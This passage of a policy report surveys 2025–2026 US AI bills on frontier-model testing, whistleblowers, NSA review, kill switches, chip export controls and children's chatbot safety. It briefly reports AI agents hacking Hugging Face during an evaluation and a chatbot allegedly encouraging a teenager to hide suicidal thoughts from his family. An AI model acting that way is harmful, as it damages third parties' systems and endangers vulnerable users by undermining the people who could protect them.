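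Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on a specialist security blog, made a more careful objection. It acknowledged that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly develop into active regulation. MIRI's author hoped for much the same development. Both have good reason to expect it, since the bill orders the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements within a year. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the United States should prepare to license frontier AI than about the testing programme.

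MIRI's author wanted developers to disclose information before they train a model or use it internally. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. The duty to supply information may be broader than the author acknowledged, because the bill counts a company that takes steps to start a training run as a developer. The Secretary could arguably ask that company about the run. But the Secretary would have to know about the run first, and the bill, unlike Biden's 2023 order, would not require the company to announce it.

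This gap looked more important after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal later cited recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" as a reason to pass their bill. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the Hugging Face attack took place during a cyber evaluation, so a ban on deployment would not by itself have prevented it. An early request for information might have helped, if the department had known what to ask.

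### Should testing be compulsory?

Leading developers already let CAISI test their models voluntarily. Mandatory testing would matter most when a developer refuses to cooperate or stops cooperating after a bad result. It would also let officials decide what they need to see, whereas under a voluntary agreement a company can offer access to the finished model but withhold its training data.

Forcing companies to disclose information may make them less frank, though. Under Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, governments could not use information that a company volunteered about an activity to regulate that activity. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill offers no such protection, and they want officials to use the test results to design regulation. Engineers may write more guarded internal reports if they expect the Energy Department to read them.

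Some developers had come to accept mandatory rules by the second half of 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to Trump's voluntary testing order in June by proposing mandatory third-party tests. In September, OpenAI announced that it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Neither position implies support for giving a model's weights to the Energy Department. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat with his own testing bill, argued in November that outside organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

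People who trust the testers may still distrust the politicians who oversee them. In June 2026 the administration's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month, after lawmakers from both parties had demanded to know their legal basis. The episode supports a testing law with clear conditions, because the government could remove models from the market without one. It is also a reason to worry about S. 2938 as drafted, because an administration in a dispute with a developer could use open-ended requests for information as another way to pressure it.

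### Weights, the Energy Department and open models

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. The bill would let the Secretary collect the weights of every covered model, but it has no clause on how to store them, who may see them or what happens after a theft. If the Secretary used this power fully, one department would hold the most capable models of several competing companies, making it an obvious target for foreign spies.

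Under the bill, a request "may include" a model's weights, so the Secretary does not have to collect copies of them. Evaluators could test a model on the developer's own machines, much as Illinois lets companies require auditors to read sensitive documents on company premises. Congress could make on-site testing the normal method and require special security for any copy that leaves the company.

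The risk of theft is also one argument for choosing the Energy Department over Commerce. Energy runs laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience guarding dangerous secrets and can do classified work. It also owns powerful supercomputers, and it is not the industry's main point of contact in government, a role Lutnick gave to Commerce's CAISI.

Commerce, however, already had agreements with leading developers, and its staff had tested their models. Hawley and Blumenthal did not explain in the bill how a second federal testing team would work with the first. They also provided no money for the new team, so the Energy Department would have to pay for it from its existing budget. If the department could not set aside enough, developers would have to hand over their materials to an office without enough people to examine them.

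The sponsors counted the release of an open-source system as deployment, so the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would have to comply before publishing the weights. It could then publish them whatever the tests had found. That is a permissive rule for an irreversible decision, since a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

For the same reason, the daily fine is hard to apply to open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can end a violation by switching the service off. If a developer publishes weights without complying and removes them the next day, a court might count one day of violation, or one for every day that copies remain in use. A foreign developer could publish weights online and ignore the fine. The bill might therefore burden American open-weight developers more than Chinese ones. To change that,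 Congress would need a different tool, such as limits on who may host or buy a non-compliant model.

### Why the bill stayed in committee

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees and had helped defeat the moratorium, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but industry opposition might stop it.

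In June she was still the only one of the committee's 28 members to have cosponsored the bill, and the last recorded action was its referral on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It does not appear to have had a hearing of its own, an amendment or a House companion since.

After the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, Hawley and Blumenthal tried to bypass the committee by writing to congressional leaders in September to demand a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) first reported the letter, in which they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and Trump had called the idea of AI destroying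 humanity a hoax.

Cruz was also negotiating a separate bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would require developers to show that they took reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that it would also let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test products, and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. The testing bill, S. 2938, does not preempt state laws, which helps explain why safety groups could support it so easily and why Cruz, a chairman who wants federal rules to replace state ones, had no reason to hurry.

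By the end of September, Hawley was putting more effort into liability. At a Senate hearing, he compared AI agents to other products and said companies should pay when recklessly designed agents cause serious harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence. He also objected to proposals that would let AI companies help write their own rules.

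In October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. People who knowingly run agents that recklessly cause hacking damage would also be liable, and federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop offenders.

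This approach needs no testing programme, but in most cases it would apply only after an attack, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew. The two bills would work well together, because a developer that had received a formal Energy Department report on its model's hacking abilities could hardly claim ignorance in court.

Although it has not passed, S. 2938 gave two senators a finished text to promote within weeks of a frightening incident, when other members were only announcing bills they had yet to introduce. Any senator can also offer parts of it as an amendment to a must-pass bill, such as the NDAA. Hawley's support for compulsory testing also made it hard for opponents to dismiss the idea as a Democratic one. The bill's influence on the later proposals is harder to show. Cruz's negotiators also discussed government testing, but nobody involved has publicly credited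 Hawley and Blumenthal.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Testers see only what a company gives them, so they may need insiders to reveal what it has withheld. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill lists Hawley, Blackburn and three Democrats, including Klobuchar, as cosponsors.

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* why this often fails in AI, where a dangerous decision may be legal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

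Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The last category matters most to safety groups because the danger doesn't have to come from anything illegal. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

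The bill would require little of companies that do not punish their staff, and it had wide support. Brad Carson endorsed it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in its favour to Bill Cassidy, the Republican whose health and labour committee has jurisdiction. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in November. At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

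Whistleblower protection could also have passed as part of a larger package. The June 2026 draft of Obernolte's federal framework included it, but the FRONTIER Act that followed in July did not, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay critical of the act.

### The 30-day review and the off switch

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill is much closer than S. 2938 to the approval system journalists had described a year earlier. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

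The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Trump's June order also gives the government up to 30 days with a model, but only if the developer agrees.

The deadline addresses part of Ball's complaint, because officials could not delay a model indefinitely by asking for more information. But an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. Frequent updates would add to its workload. If the NSA used every extension, a developer that substantially modified a model four times a year could have a version under review for 240 days of the year.

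The NSA's review does not cover scheming or loss of control unless they show up as a cyber threat. But a bad result in that review would have consequences, whereas one under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not. A safety group choosing between the two would have to weigh the bill's broader testing against the NSA review's consequences for failure.

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers models that are already running. Companies would have to report incidents and build the means to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). This power would be useful against a hosted service but would do little about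 model weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

| Bill | What would be mandatory | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Joining the Energy Department's programme and supplying materials on request | Only if the developer fails to take part or supply materials |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (Grassley) | Not retaliating against workers who report dangers or violations | Never |
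| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer–Lawler) | NSA review before release and after substantial changes | Until the developer carries out NSA recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu–Moran) | A working means of shutdown, and incident reports | When Homeland Security judges it too dangerous |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents | When a court agrees, after an attorney general sues |

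Any of these bills that has not become law will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In November, Gottheimer thought the next Congress could begin with national security and critical infrastructure, and he named chip policy among the other areas where members might pass a law.

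## Chip exports and the national-security argument

While the testing bills were still in committee, Congress moved much further on bills to keep advanced AI chips out of China. By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three of the chip bills into the NDAA, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Safety groups had supported such restrictions, but most of the pressure came from lawmakers who wanted to keep America ahead of China.

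### Why chip controls suited a Republican Congress

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can design the best chips or build the machines that make them. Chips are also physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas a researcher can take an idea to another company and a thief can copy a model's weights. For these reasons, safety groups regard computing power as the easiest input to govern.

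The Commerce Department already licensed exports of advanced chips, so Congress could tighten an existing system without creating a regulator. Chip controls also limit China more than they limit American AI developers. American chipmakers lose sales, and Nvidia and AMD fought the bills. But a company that trains models in California takes on no new obligations and may find chips easier to buy.

A member of Congress could therefore vote for the export controls without any view on whether AI might escape human control. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argued in the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* that American chips must not fuel China's "military modernization or surveillance state".

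Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed one of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, alongside FDD Action, a hawkish foreign-policy lobby, and American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists all three as "industry groups", although none makes chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported the same cause through its work on chip tracking and export enforcement.

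### Checking where chips go

A licence does little good if the buyer secretly sends the chips on to China. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), by Republican Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Democrat Bill Foster of Illinois, would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips. An amendment filed that August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year.

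One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server at a known place and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. A chip in Beijing therefore could not pass this test from a server in Singapore unless the smuggler could fake the chip's identity.

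The Semiconductor Industry Association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that a built-in location check could give attackers a way into the chips. A draft substitute in the U.S. House of Representatives partly addressed both objections by also accepting regular on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that still controlled the chips. These alternatives need no new hardware, but a smuggler could move chips between audits.

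The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's page *Chip Security Act*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. The announcement made it harder to argue that tracking was infeasible.

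### Serving American buyers first

The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) would require a company to advertise advanced chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days before applying for a licence to sell them to China or another country of concern. Americans who asked for some or all of the chips would get priority if they took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.

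The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips or for comparable ones that relied on similar production. If Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company and no American buyer had asked for them, one overdue American order for a comparable chip could still block the licence. With demand as high as it was in 2025, this condition might have amounted to a ban.

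The Senate included the measure in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which passed 77 to 20, MeriTalk reported. Negotiators dropped it from the final law after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. The measure's sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objected that the rule would damage the world market for American chips because it covered about two dozen countries. Safety groups had a different reason for caution. Giving American buyers priority changes who builds frontier AI more than how much of it gets built, since a chip that goes to an American developer instead of a Chinese one still trains AI models.

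### The H200 decision and the OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A rule in January relaxed licensing for the H200 and AMD's MI325X, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred from sale to China.

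Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded within weeks by introducing the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in the House. It would cancel existing licences and ban new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary sent Congress a strategy on chip exports. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so a secretary who wanted sales to resume could write it quickly.

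After that, Commerce would have to show Congress each proposed licence 30 days before approving it. FDD Action (2026) compared this to the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents of a sale he favoured would need two-thirds of both houses to block it in that time.

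The later U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, from Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has no such blocking procedure but adds a stronger rule. It divides chips into two classes:

- For chips such as the H200, Commerce must give Congress 30 days' notice and certify, among other things, that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military or intelligence services.
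- For more powerful chips, Commerce must refuse every licence. This class also includes data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that pass a much lower performance threshold.

The lower threshold would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip just weak enough to escape the ban. The ban has no end date in this text, but officials could change its technical limits starting two years after the strategy reached Congress.

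It is not clear whether the final version is permanent. Lau and colleagues describe the November revision as a permanent ban, while Eastland reported a ban of "at least 18 months" on Blackwell-class chips. An 18-month ban starting at the end of 2026 would expire in mid-2028, while Trump was still president.

Neither published text deals directly with remote access. A Chinese developer can rent time on advanced chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China. The revised OVERWATCH Act contains limits on such rentals, with support from Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Commerce issued an interim rule on the same problem on 16 November 2026, but a future administration could withdraw it more easily than it could repeal a law.

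### The 2026 defence bill

In July 2026, sponsors arranged to put the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act into the Senate's NDAA, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply American controls to foreign suppliers, including the Dutch company ASML.

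Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to get them removed or softened (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The same strategy had defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

Records that Mast released on 19 November made the national-security argument harder to repeat. They showed that, by 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments.

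An H200 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If Tencent ran 150,000 of them in one cluster at full capacity, it would pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in most frontier bills, in about eight days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer, but these sales were clearly large enough to support one of that size. The OVERWATCH certification would be hard to give for a buyer on the Pentagon's list.

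The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Banks, Warren and the MATCH Act's sponsor, the Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, all cited Nvidia's troubles when they called for the bills to pass.

The measures were in the Senate bill months before the scandal, but the scandal probably helped them survive the final negotiations, the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed. The White House had also changed its approach. Although it had not endorsed the bills, it gave advice on the MATCH Act and added the remote-access language to the OVERWATCH Act. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, whose party had just won the House, both supported adding chip restrictions.

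On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed. Negotiators had made few changes. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work. Either location tracking or inventory monitoring would satisfy the Chip Security Act.

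The final text of the NDAA was due within days, and both houses still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law.

Safety groups can claim only modest credit for this. They contributed an endorsement and technical work, but the committee, which voted 42 to 0 for the bill, did not need much persuading. The hawks had their own lobbyists and their own reasons for supporting it.

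### Do controls buy time for safety?

People who support the controls on safety grounds think a large American lead in computing power would leave room for caution. If Chinese developers are a year behind, an American company can spend a month on testing without being overtaken, and Congress can require that testing with less fear of the consequences. Controls also keep the number of companies at the frontier small, which should make it easier for them to reach any later agreement.

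This depends on how Americans use the time. None of the three bills requires an American developer to test a model or delay a release, and American companies also compete with one another. A company two months ahead of its nearest American rival may feel just as much pressure to hurry even if its Chinese rivals are a year behind.

Others argue that export controls deepen the race by signaling to Beijing that Washington regards AI as a contest for power, and by giving China a stronger reason to build its own chips. A country that has lost access to American chips may also be less willing to discuss limits on dangerous AI. Still, the methods in the Chip Security Act might also be useful in an agreement on such limits, because each side would want to know where the other's chips were.

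Nvidia argues that Chinese companies will write software for American chips and stay dependent on American suppliers if they are allowed to buy them. Otherwise, it says, they will turn to Huawei, and other countries may follow. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American controls. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

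The Huawei figures suggest that Chinese companies are replacing American chips, but H200 sales might not have stopped this, since China might want its own chips whatever Washington allows. The 880,000 approved chips outnumber Huawei's shipments for the half-year, so the sales would have greatly increased the computing power available to Chinese developers. Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington influence only if it is willing to cut off supply eventually.

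The satellite comparison is weaker for chips than it looks, because China still relies on foreign machines to make advanced chips. The MATCH Act is meant to preserve that reliance. But it would work only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperated or gave in to American pressure, and either government might resent being forced.

Much of the debate over chip exports depends on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. Both versions of the OVERWATCH Act order the government to study that question. In the Senate version, the ban on the most powerful chips takes effect whatever the study finds.

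### The price of the argument

The national-security argument brought safety groups allies they could not have won by talking about loss of control. Those allies do not necessarily support domestic AI regulation. Jay Obernolte, a leading House supporter of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, cosponsored the Chip Security Act. His positions are consistent if the aim is to beat China, since the Act slows Chinese developers and the moratorium removes obstacles for American ones. Trump used the same reasoning when he postponed his testing order in May 2026.

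Safety groups can reply that a country with a secure lead has time to test its models. But politicians rarely consider a lead secure, and they could cite Huawei's growth to justify either tighter export controls or fewer rules for American companies.

Mast's original bill called for a national security strategy on access to chips. The Senate's OVERWATCH Act calls instead for an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", including a plan to win the race and recommendations for policy changes. An administration hostile to regulation could use that document to recommend weaker safety rules. The act would also make it easier for approved American companies to build data centres in many other countries, by exempting them from some export licences as long as they kept most of their computing power in the United States.

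Export controls can also affect American developers more directly. When the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to Lau and colleagues. None of the three chip bills set conditions for using export powers in that way.

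## Child safety as a route to AI regulation

Like chip controls, child protection let members of Congress act on AI without taking a view on loss of control, but it restricted American developers as well as foreign ones. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for a bill to bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote the bill. They had also written the bill on testing frontier models, which remained in another committee.

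State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). A legislator can support one without relying on forecasts about future AI, because the products are already on sale and bereaved parents can testify about them. Nearly a third of American teenagers use chatbots every day, according to a Pew Research Center study cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026).

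### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. That October she sued Character Technologies, which makes the app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had a $2.7 billion licensing deal with the company. Garcia alleged that her son became dependent on chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, that some of the conversations were sexual, and that the app responded inadequately when he wrote about harming himself. She also blamed the app's design, alleging that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and programmed its characters to imitate human mannerisms.

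In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a valid claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused the death. But the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) answered two legal questions that matter for later cases.

Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, so Garcia could bring a product claim over the missing age check, but not over ideas or expressions within the app, such as an offensive sentence. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model were also expression.

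The free-speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train and fine-tune a model, and that Conway had not considered the developers' rights. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman wrote that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope or encourage so many lawsuits that lawyers would "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

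No appeals court resolved the matter, and the district judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so a jury never decided whether the app contributed to her son's death. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company declared bankruptcy in October 2026.

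Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, the family says he first used ChatGPT for homework, and that it became his confidant and then a "suicide coach". The Raines allege that the chatbot encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 filing and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

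The Raine case extended the issue from role-playing apps to ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant made by OpenAI, one of the frontier developers that safety groups want to regulate. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

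Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 September 2025, as did Robbie Torney for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised memory features that build up "a psychiatric profile of our kids". That month the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot companies, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, a commentary supporting the bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October.

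### The GUARD Act

The bill's full name is the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act. The committee narrowed it before the vote. An early version would have required a verified account from every chatbot user, and the House companion kept that rule, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), requires age checks only for AI companions. Their providers would have to:

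- freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect, until its user proved to be an adult
- verify the age of each new user, and repeat the check periodically
- block anyone the check identified as a minor.

A company could rely on a government ID or on age information that a bank, app store or operating system had already checked, but not just on a birth date the user typed in.

The definition of a companion is still broad, covering a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT could arguably qualify whenever a teenager confides in it. OpenAI might then have to verify all its users or make ChatGPT respond less warmly.

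Chatbots of every kind would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are not human, and could not pose as therapists or other licensed professionals. It would be a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves, with a maximum fine of $250,000 per offence. Violations of the age rules would carry civil penalties of the same size, so a company that let 100 minors use a companion could owe $25 million if a court counted each minor as a separate violation.

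The bill had 19 cosponsors when the committee reported it in May 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists six Republicans among them, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee. The bill does not appear to have had a floor vote since, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The bill also has competition. Ted Cruz voted for it in committee but had just introduced his own chatbot bill, based on family accounts that parents manage, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In June, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The House has passed a package of online safety bills that several senators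 called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Nearly everyone in Congress wants to protect children from chatbots, but members have not agreed on how.

### Privacy and speech objections to age checks

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, acknowledged that the amendment had addressed some of its broadest concerns. It still opposed the bill because companies would have to collect proof of age and parents could not decide whether their child might use an AI companion. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill in committee but had doubts about the security of the data.

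The amended text partly addresses these privacy concerns. Companies could collect only the data they needed to verify a user's age, would have to encrypt it in transit, could not sell or share it, and could keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. But thieves can steal data before a company deletes it, and companies would have to collect data again for repeated checks. Some adults will also hesitate to confide in a chatbot after submitting identity documents, even if the company handles them perfectly.

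In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argued that legislators were copying age checks and blanket bans that had not worked for social media. She preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls work best when a parent already knows about the problem. According to Garcia's complaint, her son's therapist did not know that he used Character.AI and blamed social media for his difficulties.

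New York chose a less intrusive method. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 requires companies to disable a list of harmful features for minors and for anyone whose age they have not verified, according to Scary Mommy's *New York’s New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). An adult who refuses an age check can therefore keep using the chatbot without those features, whereas under the GUARD Act the company would freeze the account.

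The free-speech problem is harder to avoid through careful drafting. Conway let Garcia sue over design, which she treated separately from content, but the GUARD Act defines a companion partly by what it tells the user, such as responses suggesting affection. New York prohibits chatbots from flattering users or claiming to have emotions. If courts decide that a model's output is speech, companies will have a good argument that such rules regulate content. This would also affect safety groups, because a developer could raise the same defence if its model explained how to make a pathogen.

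### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. In Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared a chatbot to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue if it injures their child. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a developer would be liable for harm caused by:

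- a failure to take reasonable care in designing the product
- inadequate instructions or warnings
- a product that did not live up to an explicit promise
- a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the user misused it in a foreseeable way.

In the last case, the developer would be liable however careful it had been. To prove a design defective, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. Garcia's lawyers, for example, might have pointed to an app that checked ages. The bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to users under 18, and companies could not use their terms of service to waive its protections. It would also apply to earlier harm if the victim sued after it became law.

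Durbin and Hawley cited the deaths of teenagers in the bill's findings, but they did not limit the bill to chatbots or children. It covers almost any software that makes predictions or decisions, with no threshold for computing power. A business could sue over financial losses or damaged property. The definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily escape liability by saying it had not intended the model's behavior.

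The AI LEAD Act has made much less progress than the GUARD Act. The American Institute of Physics page *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) lists four cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill also does not appear to have moved in the second half of 2026.

### SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

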